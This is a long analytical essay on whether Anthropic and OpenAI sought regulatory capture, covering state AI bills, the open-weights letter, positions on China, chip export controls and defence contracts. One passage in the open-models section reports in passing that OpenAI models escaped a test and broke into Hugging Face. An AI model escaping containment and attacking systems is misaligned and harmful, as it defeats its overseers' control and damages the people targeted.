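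In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The quarrel seems to have started with SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose more and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. OpenAI said it could "live with it", but only after the bill had passed.

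Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. He said he would have preferred a single federal standard, and that Anthropic had backed the state law only because federal lawmakers had made no progress. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry, comparing them to the labels on food and medicine.

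Clark's point about thresholds is a good answer to the complaint about fixed costs, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic backed SB 53. The company had already proposed its own transparency rules as a model for federal law, so it probably expected the bill to be easy to obey. If so, its support is weak evidence of its motive.

OpenAI's behaviour is a better test, because OpenAI sells much the same product as Anthropic and any barrier to new competitors would have protected both. If that protection were the main attraction of these laws, both companies should have supported them equally. They did both support one bill in May 2026, Illinois's SB 315, which would require safety reports from AI labs, Axios reported.

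OpenAI and Anthropic backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the results, and allowed the state attorney general to sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Their shared business model cannot explain the difference. Anthropic may fear catastrophe more, or it may believe that its customers like a company that accepts strict rules.

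Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026, and this time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on X. Kahn quoted him as saying that Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Amodei said that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempted companies that earned little or spent little on training, or applied only to the most advanced models.

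These exemptions are hard to reconcile with a plan to crush startups and fit better with a plan to slow down other large developers, which the rules would still cover. But the rules would also cover Anthropic, and by Salop and Scheffman's reasoning it would gain only if its own costs rose by less than prices did. Nobody has shown that Anthropic would comply more cheaply than Google, a much larger company with long experience of guarding data.

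Sacks then raised a different objection. He warned that an AI regulator would become "a DMV for AI" (the Department of Motor Vehicles is the American licensing office known for its queues), and that models would wait for approval while China went ahead. Exempting small companies would not prevent this delay. Kahn defended regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although he accepted that big chains probably find the rules easier to obey. The comparison is a little generous to regulation, because losing one of 3,000 restaurants matters much less than losing one of the handful of companies that can train frontier models.

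In the same debate, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker didn't name his sources, so the reported remark should count for very little as evidence unless one of them comes forward.

### The open-weights letter

Companies had to take sides more openly in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3 model. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot announced it on 17 July and planned to release the full weights by the 27th. K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a much lower price.

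Cheap Chinese models had already taken a good deal of business. By April 2026, Chinese labs were handling more than 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

Some officials again wanted to restrict these models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. Officials had also drafted an executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches involving the Chinese models they hosted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Opponents inside the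 government stopped these plans, but Kimi K3 prompted officials to revive them.

Nearly 200 startups, calling themselves the Little Tech Association, were the first to protest, writing to the administration in the week after the launch. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they warned a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic.

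On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter on X. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, who asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and argued that distillation was usually a legitimate technique. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they release it, but said that open models also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) later added many more names, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Anthropic was not among them.

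Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) said that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open models. The table shows how well that explanation fits.

| Company | What it offers | How open models affect its business | Open-weights letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More models mean more demand for chips | Signed at the start |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, including access to other companies' models | More customers for its cloud | Signed at the start |
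| Meta | Open-weight Llama models, among other things | It wants to remain free to publish | Signed at the start |
| Replit | Software built on other companies' models | Cheaper supplies | Signed at the start |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Investment in startups | Cheaper supplies for companies they own part of | Signed at the start |
| Google | Closed Gemini models, open Gemma models and cloud computing | Both helps and harms it | Signed a day or two later |
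| OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Free competitors push down its prices | Signed a day or two later |
| Anthropic | Closed Claude models | Free competitors push down its prices | Did not sign |

Commercial interest easily explains the early signatures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Commercial interest explains the closed developers' decisions less well, since OpenAI signed and Anthropic, which has a similar business, refused.

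Signing required almost nothing of a company, so the signatures are poor evidence of what the signatories would do. Three days later Nvidia asked for more when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members contribute code and research to shared security tools. Shivam noted in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that neither Google nor OpenAI joined. Microsoft joined and contributed tools for finding bugs.

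### What OpenAI said in public and in private

The New York Times report gives a different picture of OpenAI than the company's signature does. Five people close to the discussions told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied Washington regulators over concerns about Chinese open-source models. Three people said that executives of the two companies, and some of their investors, were trying to persuade regulators to increase restrictions on those models, citing the global economy, AI safety and national security.

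The Information, citing its own sources, similarly reported that the two companies were "quietly lobbying" for the government to review models from competitors like Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as well as their own. A month later the Times published another report on the subject, based on interviews with more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarised that report.

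All this testimony is anonymous, and some of it may come from people who work for the companies' rivals. The Times has disclosed that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Still, two newsrooms reached similar conclusions, and OpenAI's public record supports them. OpenAI asked for action against Chinese models in March 2025. Dean Ball, who has since become its head of strategic futures, wrote after the launch of Kimi K3 that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

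OpenAI did not necessarily contradict itself by signing the letter. The letter never mentions China, and a lobbyist could argue that restricting Kimi K3 would not be "premature". An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. Still, most readers would assume that a company that signed the letter wanted the government to leave open models alone, whereas OpenAI wanted something narrower, if the reports are right.

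Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that OpenAI may also have signed out of self-interest, because it feared a government that decides which models anyone can sell. In June the administration had in effect forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over security concerns. A power to ban Kimi K3 could one day be used against GPT, so a closed developer doesn't always gain from restrictions on its open competitors.

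The lobbying over Meta and SpaceXAI is harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI discussed with officials how to identify models that needed a longer review, based on capabilities such as hacking. A company that feared catastrophe would have good reason to support reviewing any model that could help a criminal attack a power station, whoever built it. But the leading developers would also want competitors who are catching up to face the same delays. The rivals wanted the government to concentrate on Anthropic and OpenAI, which would serve their own interests just as well.

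The threshold the companies wanted for the rules would be further evidence of their motives. A threshold so low that it covered harmless models would suggest that they wanted to hinder competitors. Fear of catastrophe would be a better explanation if they wanted the rules to cover only models capable of serious attacks, even if those included Meta's.

### Anthropic's refusal

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

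He thought a ban would not reduce either of the dangers he feared. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. This danger did not depend on whether American businesses used Chinese models, or on whether the models were open, he argued, and the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret and gave to the army. His other fear was that criminals or terrorists would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models could be riskier in this case, because nobody can withdraw or monitor them. But the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so forbidding those businesses to use the models would not protect anyone.

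Instead he made three requests:

- **Chips:** the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- **Distillation:** the government should act against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale.
- **Testing:** all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risks are those of a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Less capable models would be exempt.

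The first two requests would cost Anthropic almost nothing and hold back its Chinese competitors. The third would require Anthropic to spend money and time on every major release, so it is the best evidence in the post that the company would accept a burden. That burden would be lighter for Anthropic than for many of its competitors, because it already tests its models and they would have to catch up. Amodei also thought that testing had to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thought China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because it doesn't want a pandemic either.

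In the same post, Amodei admitted that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but said this had never been his goal. If Anthropic had mainly wanted protection, it would have had reason to ask for a ban, which officials were seriously considering in July 2026. Instead Amodei, its chief executive, published an argument against a ban, which opponents of one could use. This counts against the simplest version of the regulatory capture explanation.

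Amodei's denial does not carry much weight. The same Times report said that officials were already more likely to restrict particular Chinese models than to ban the whole category, so he was renouncing something that Anthropic probably would not have got. He was also writing after days of public criticism. The denial and the reports of private lobbying could both be true, because a company can oppose a ban on open models as a category and still want sanctions on the developer of Kimi K3, which officials had accused of distilling an Anthropic model. For an American startup that used Kimi, sanctions might have much the same effect as a ban.

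Anthropic could easily have ended the argument by signing the letter, as OpenAI had just shown. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described the company as the most prominent holdout. Its refusal drew accusations from Sacks and others while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but objected to its claims that open models make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

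He gave biology as his example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. The letter's supporters had a recent example from computer security. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, closed models refused to help the victims analyse the attack. Hugging Face instead ran an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Shivam reported that Hugging Face used it to examine more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Both examples are reasonable, and they suggest that the answer depends on the kind of attack.

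A company that lobbied only for its own advantage would probably have signed and kept quiet about biology. Anthropic's refusal is only moderate evidence that it believed what it said, because its opinion also suits a seller of closed models and because it could withstand some unpopularity. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* pointed out that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that customers continued to pay its high prices.

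The same article mentioned that Anthropic and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had joined a petition asking the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. A slower race would reduce Anthropic's growth somewhat, a sacrifice we would expect from a company that feared catastrophe. But it might also keep the leading companies ahead, so the petition does not fully show which of the two explanations is right.

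### What the critics wanted

Some analysts quoted in Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* thought OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, just wanted to eliminate the competition. The companies that opposed the ban had at least as much money at stake. Forlini did not believe either side's talk of democracy and American leadership. She thought some of the concern was genuine, but that everyone who opposed the ban had a business interest in opposing it.

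Thousands of smaller companies running open models would bring Nvidia more chip sales and make it less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two are among its biggest customers, but both are trying to depend on Nvidia less, partly by building their own chips. Amodei's first request would also stop Nvidia from selling its powerful chips to China. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, openly acknowledged that his company stood to gain from Chinese models. He said they could "apply some price pressure", which everyone would welcome given how much they were spending on AI.

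The letter's signatories also asked the government to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared data and tools. Stigler would have recognised this as a request for a subsidy, since public money for computing would go largely to companies that sell chips or rent out data centres, several of which had signed the letter.

Meta and the venture capitalists had other reasons. Meta would have come under the government reviews that Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly trying to extend. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind Andreessen's bootleggers-and-Baptists argument, owns shares in companies that would have to pay more for AI if cheap models disappeared. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. Bill Gurley told the Times that the dispute was between "the people who want OpenAI and Anthropic to own everything" and everybody else, but his description is less convincing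 because he invests in startups.

Two signatories, Google and Amazon, had financial interests on both sides. They have invested billions of dollars in closed developers, including Anthropic, and would share in their profits. They also rent out the computers on which people run open models. According to the Times, both companies spent the week before the letter trying to stay out of the argument. Their decision to sign is a little more informative than Nvidia's, although it may show only which of their businesses they expected to matter more.

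In the Times's August report, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". He thought it was mostly about money and market power, with the security argument added on. By then the administration had dropped strong measures for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Whatever their motives, OpenAI and Anthropic had at most attempted regulatory capture, and their rivals' campaign influenced the outcome more.

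A proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, may yet provide a better test of the companies' motives. The Institute reported that the leading labs were asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against theft and distillation without the risk of being sued for acting as a cartel. It proposed granting this on the condition that any lab using the safe harbour publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a regular schedule, once each version had passed an independent safety evaluation.

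A lab that mainly wanted protection from thieves might accept, even though it would lose some sales to its own free models, while one that mainly wanted protection from open-weight competition would refuse. The second lab could still say it feared misuse of the published models, but it would have to explain why the independent evaluation was not good enough.

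## What the companies said about China, and when

People use the word "hawkish" for three opinions about China that need not go together. The first is a fear of what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI. The second is that an American lead gives time for safety, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and test its models without falling behind. The third, which some companies argue, is that the government should avoid regulating AI at home because regulation would let China win.

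A company that fears authoritarian power, or wants time for safety, can still ask for strict regulation of its own work. Citing China as a reason not to regulate is more convenient for a company, so it is weaker evidence of what the company believes.

Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. A company that started warning about China only after these events may have been trying to win favor with the new administration or hold back a new competitor.

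### Before the election

Dario Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the day Anthropic published its first security proposals. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) never named China. He said that giving up AI in the United States would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values". But he spent more time on biology, and thought that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack. He warned that "bad actors" could build their own AI, steal it from a company's servers or adapt an open-source model.

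Amodei asked Congress to secure the whole supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models, and said that companies like his "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards". He said that controlling the supply chain would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". Those standards would require new models to pass safety tests before release, which he accepted might slow AI development substantially. He was using foreign competition as an argument for regulating AI companies once America had secured its lead.

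Exactly a year later, Altman published an op-ed in the Washington Post about who would control the future of AI. He described two possibilities, a US-led democratic coalition or authoritarian governments that would use AI to expand their power, and wrote, "There is no third option." He quoted Vladimir Putin on ruling the world and mentioned China's aim of leading in AI by 2030. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) summarised the op-ed as a plan for "democratic AI" to prevail.

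The first of Altman's four proposals was security, including defences to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data. He also wanted more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms for AI. He suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model for these bodies, and he thought the norms would require "an ongoing dialogue" with China.

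In an interview the day before, Altman said he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* inferred from Altman's tone that he thought the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. The op-ed did not ask for relief from any law, but unlike Amodei, Altman did not say that the country should use its lead to impose strict standards on companies like his.

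### After the election and DeepSeek

About a week after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the United States should tighten its limits on chip sales to China. He had made the same case a few weeks earlier in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former Trump adviser, so R1 did not prompt his argument, though the 2024 presidential election might have.

Amodei argued that when training becomes more efficient, developers spend the savings on training a better model, so they still need more chips. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. Several American companies would have that many. If China did too, he argued, it could devote more of its talent and money to military uses and might take the lead in everything. If it didn't, the United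 States and its allies would be ahead for a while, and might use AI to build still better AI and keep their advantage.

DeepSeek looked like a counterexample, because it had reported training V3, the model on which R1 was based, for only $6 million. Amodei answered that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the leading American models by a factor of about two. It would therefore be roughly on trend for V3 to cost an eighth as much as American models from the year before. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He thought a buyer could hide a purchase of that size from the authorities, but not one of $10 billion or $100 billion.

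In this essay Amodei was mainly worried about authoritarian power. He wanted to keep China from military dominance, and he did not repeat his 2023 argument that a lead would give America time to regulate its own companies. The essay also contains some salesmanship, such as his claim that on coding and several other tasks there was "just no comparison" between Claude and DeepSeek's models. We would expect someone mainly guarding trade secrets to complain about reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, but Amodei took no position on them. He said he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries and wanted China to share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

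In its submission of 6 March 2025, Anthropic argued that the theft of a single model could undo much of what the chip controls had achieved, which made lab security part of China policy. Axios (2025) reported that Amodei and Jack Clark planned to meet the House China Select Committee, among others, the following week and urge a strong stance against China.

Anthropic also asked for less regulation of AI companies than Amodei had in 2023. He had wanted compulsory security standards and safety tests that every new model had to pass. The company now asked the government to develop security standards and use its purchasing to reward labs for better security. It said testing should be compulsory if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. Anthropic had kept both ideas but made them easier for a Republican administration to accept.

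A week later, OpenAI used China to support requests that had little to do with theft. It complained that state AI laws were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It wanted developers that joined a voluntary federal partnership to be exempt from state rules that "focus on frontier model security", citing California's SB 1047 as an example. In the same list of requests, it asked the government for classified intelligence about foreign spies.

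OpenAI also cited China when defending its right to train models on copyrighted work under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies could not. In October, OpenAI (2025) made a similar argument about electricity, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. China's advantage in electricity is real, and the point about copyright may be right too. But OpenAI would have wanted cheap power and free training data even if China had no AI industry.

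OpenAI's proposals left out the dialogue with China that Altman had called for in 2024. OpenAI proposed to bar China from "democratic AI systems" and described the rest of the world, apart from China's few allies, as a "Total Addressable Market", the business term for everyone who might buy a product. OpenAI's Christopher Lehane said the Trump administration had been "incredibly accessible", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

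OpenAI proposed less than the ban on Chinese models that MLex reported in its headline. It suggested banning Chinese equipment, and models that violate privacy or create risks such as intellectual property theft, as a security requirement for data centres in friendly countries. This would still keep Chinese competitors out of some markets. But it is more clearly connected to theft than a general ban would be, so it is weaker evidence of regulatory capture.

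| Date | Speaker | Who the adversary is | What an American lead is for | What the speaker wanted from regulation at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei | Unnamed adversaries and "bad actors" | Time to impose safety standards | Compulsory security standards and tests |
| July 2024 | Altman | Authoritarian governments, including Russia and China | Spreading the benefits of AI and democratic values | No specific rules or exemptions |
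| January 2025 | Amodei | The Chinese government | Preventing Chinese military dominance | Not discussed |
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic | China and other foreign threats | National security and prosperity | Government tests, compulsory if there is evidence of critical risks |
| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party | Prosperity, freedom and a larger market for American AI | Exemption from state AI laws, and protection for fair use |

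### The critics' case

Grace Werner argued in the magazine Palladium in 2024 that over the previous two years the labs and their investors had gone from promising benefits for all humanity to describing a contest between nations that only one side could win. She suggested that they wanted to avoid regulation for as long as possible, gain an advantage over domestic competitors, or profit from geopolitical conflict. She did not think money explained everything, because the early writings of Amodei and Altman had convinced her that both men really believed the winner would take all.

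One of Werner's main quotations is misleading. In his op-ed, Altman warned about what would happen if "they" took the lead, meaning authoritarian regimes and movements in general. Werner replaced "they" with "[the Chinese]", which makes the op-ed look more like an attack on China than it was. Her account of a change still fits OpenAI fairly well, and the company's March 2025 submission fits it better than anything Altman had written when her article appeared. It fits Anthropic less well, because Amodei was already talking about adversaries and the national lead in July 2023.

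In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accused companies and governments of promoting a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He based much of his case against the companies on their submissions of March 2025, quoting OpenAI's complaint that state laws could "undermine our national security" and Google's request for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Both companies did ask for less regulation at home, and both gave competition with other countries as a reason.

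His evidence against Anthropic is much weaker. He wrote that the company had urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to "rapid AI deployment", but he left out the next four words, "at the federal agencies". Anthropic was asking the government to make it easier for federal employees to use AI. He also quoted the company's call for "comprehensive government awareness" as China advanced, but in that passage Anthropic was arguing for government testing of models.

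Abiri made a similar mistake with the 2023 testimony. He wrote that Amodei said "pausing" American AI development would hand its power to adversaries. Amodei had said "relinquishing", which means giving up the technology altogether, and later in the same testimony he said that a substantial slowdown might be necessary.

Abiri also raised an objection that applies even if every company was sincere. He pointed out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Amodei thought that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. A lead that short may not give Congress enough time to write a law, let alone give anyone time to test models under it. Amodei's answer was that strict chip controls would lengthen the lead.

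Anthropic's language could also have changed without any change in its fears. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht observed that Republicans had little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might agree to make a strategic one safer. People who feared catastrophe therefore had a reason to talk about national security. Leicht thought leading developers had a selfish reason to do the same, because a company with close ties to the government and expensive security is hard for a newcomer to displace. He did not claim to know which of these incentives had influenced any particular company.

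### What the dates can rule out

The companies' defenders can reply that nobody adopts a position to please an administration that doesn't exist yet. This is a good reply for Anthropic, because Amodei asked for secure labs and a secure chip supply more than fifteen months before Trump won the election and eighteen months before DeepSeek released R1.

Only part of OpenAI's position on China appears in Altman's op-ed of July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Altman warned about authoritarian AI and stolen weights, but he didn't ask for an exemption from state laws or argue that copyright restrictions could make the US lose the AI race. OpenAI was doing both by March 2025. Those are also the parts of its China policy that would save it the most trouble.

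Anthropic's early start does not prove that it was indifferent to politics, because officials in Washington were worried about China long before Trump returned to office. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in 2022. In June 2023, a month before Amodei testified, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI. Amodei could have pleased many senators by naming China and did not, which suggests that he was not simply telling them what they wanted to hear. But the hearing was titled "Principles for Regulation", so calling for regulation there did not take much courage.

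The requests a company kept making after they had become inconvenient are more informative. In June, Clark (2025) urged Congress, in almost the same words Anthropic had used in March, to strengthen controls on computing power and restrict the export of certain model weights. A month later, in its response to the administration's AI Action Plan, Anthropic said that the country still needed strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers. Those standards would apply to Anthropic itself, and the administration had little enthusiasm for regulating AI.

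### Chips, customers and Nvidia

In March 2025, Anthropic went well beyond general support for export controls by asking the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced in 2024 for sale to China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's best chips at the initial training of a model, but it is very good at generating text, and developers need to generate huge amounts of text when they train reasoning models.

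Anthropic also wanted changes to the Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 H100 chips at a time, worth about $40 million, without a review. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this and asked for a lower threshold. On 30 April 2025, it repeated its support for strict controls in *Securing America's compute advantage*.

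OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about China and suggested that the government might extend its controls to chips for running models at large scale. It disagreed with Anthropic about the rest of the world, and wanted to move many more countries into the top tier and abolish the limits on how much computing power each country could buy. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* later contrasted Altman's language about democracy with Anthropic's demand for tighter controls.

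Anthropic's stance put it in conflict with Nvidia. Amodei wrote that if DeepSeek had any H100s, someone must have smuggled them, since the United States had never allowed their sale to China. Nvidia had said that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". Anthropic was also asking the government to take sales away from a company whose chips it needed, and a supplier with more orders than it can fill can retaliate against a customer that opposes its interests. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing* that both companies opposed a crackdown on open-weight models in July 2026.

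Anthropic's willingness to risk angering Nvidia is some evidence that it sincerely holds its position, but probably not strong evidence. Nvidia would hurt itself by driving away a large customer. A ban on chip sales to China could also help a developer that is short of chips, because its Chinese competitors would have fewer and manufacturers might have more capacity to supply American buyers. A company that cared only about money could therefore support the same controls.

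OpenAI would enjoy these benefits too, so they do not explain why Anthropic pushed harder. OpenAI's plans to expand abroad explain some of the difference, since they gave it a reason to want other countries to have plenty of chips. But Anthropic was also trying to sell its models around the world, and strict limits on middle-tier countries offered it no obvious commercial advantage. Amodei's fear of Chinese military power explains Anthropic's support for those limits better than profit does.

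A developer that refuses to serve Chinese-owned customers gives up money it could have collected, so refusing looks more clearly like a sacrifice than lobbying for chip controls does. But if the developer has more customers than it has computing power to serve, it can sell the same capacity to someone else, and its net loss may be much smaller than the payments it turned away. Refusing may also make it harder for Chinese competitors to distil its models.

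### Beijing's charge of self-interest

In September 2026 Amodei called on American labs to work together to slow frontier AI development, so that safeguards and regulators could keep up. The Trump administration rejected the idea, saying that the United States couldn't risk slowing down because China wasn't slowing down. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state laws eighteen months earlier.

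According to the Trivium China Podcast, China also issued a diplomatic statement rejecting a coordinated slowdown, and the state newspaper Global Times questioned Amodei's motives. China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the risks of AI that indirectly accused American labs of hypocrisy.

China Daily's accusation is somewhat plausible, since a slowdown might help Anthropic stay ahead and Amodei had spent years trying to keep advanced chips out of China. But the newspaper belongs to the Chinese government, which wants those chips and objects to American controls, so the paper's opinion of his motives is not independent evidence.

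Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thought that Beijing took the risks of AI seriously but would not accept that its own progress was the problem. If she is right, Amodei's two aims conflict. He wants China to agree to safety tests, but he also wants to deny it the chips it needs to compete, which gives Beijing a reason to suspect that the tests are another way of holding it back.

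The call for a slowdown is still hard to explain as an attempt to please China hawks in Washington, who were bound to object that a slowdown would help Beijing. It is much closer to Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony that strict standards might have to slow the industry down.

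## Defence contracts and conflicts with the US government

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded both facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in a lawsuit Anthropic brought after a dispute with the department. OpenAI had also become a military supplier. The companies that campaigned hardest for security did go on to sell to the military, as the contract explanation predicts. But other explanations are also consistent with those sales, so the order of events matters more.

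### Which came first

| Date | Security campaign | Defence work |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic and five others sign the White House commitments; Anthropic publishes its first proposals | |
| January 2024 | | OpenAI drops a blanket ban on military uses from its policy |
| May 2024 | OpenAI publishes its six security measures | |
| November 2024 | | Anthropic agrees with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies |
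| December 2024 | | OpenAI announces a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones |
| March 2025 | Both companies send the White House their requests | The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies |
| July 2025 | | Anthropic has its Pentagon award; OpenAI, Google and xAI have awards with the same ceiling |

The entries on OpenAI's defence work, the Palantir agreement and the rivals' awards are based on announcements and press reports from the time. Judge Lin's order is the source for the other defence entries.

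Anthropic published its first proposals before any defence step in the table. This counts against the contract explanation unless the company already anticipated military work, and outsiders don't know when it began to. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, before the two sides fell out in February 2026, so the vetting must have begun by August 2024, about a year before the $200 million award. A company that planned that far ahead might have started talking about security earlier still.

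However, a company needs vetted staff and secure buildings to get a clearance, and doesn't need to campaign. It needs them whatever its reasons for wanting the work, so a contractor's own security spending is poor evidence of its motive. A campaign for stronger security at *every* lab would not help one lab pass its vetting, and might help its rivals pass theirs.

One request fits the contract explanation well. In March 2025, the month the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic proposed that government purchasing reward secure labs, which would favour any lab that already had a clearance. But Anthropic had suggested something similar in July 2023.

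OpenAI's timing is more suspicious in one respect, because it began allowing military customers four months before it published its security measures. However, it signed the White House commitments while its policy still banned military use, so military contracts are a poor explanation for that signature. They could still have influenced what OpenAI asked for later.

### How much money was at stake

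Anthropic's award was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of its annual revenue rate of $65 billion by the summer of 2026. Anthropic was much smaller when it won the award, but even at a twentieth of that rate, the award would have been about 3% of its revenue. The company told investors in its prospectus that government contracts brought in less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

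The government's goodwill is worth more to Anthropic than its direct payments, because defence contractors also buy Claude. In its lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing for relief, but Judge Lin noted that the government had not rebutted the figure. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the government's trust can itself be a commercial advantage.

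So the contracts alone were too small to explain an expensive campaign. Wanting good relations with the US government is a more plausible commercial motive, and in early 2026 Anthropic had to decide how much it would give up for them.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than the one for its ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human making the decision.

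In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop those two. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract terms.

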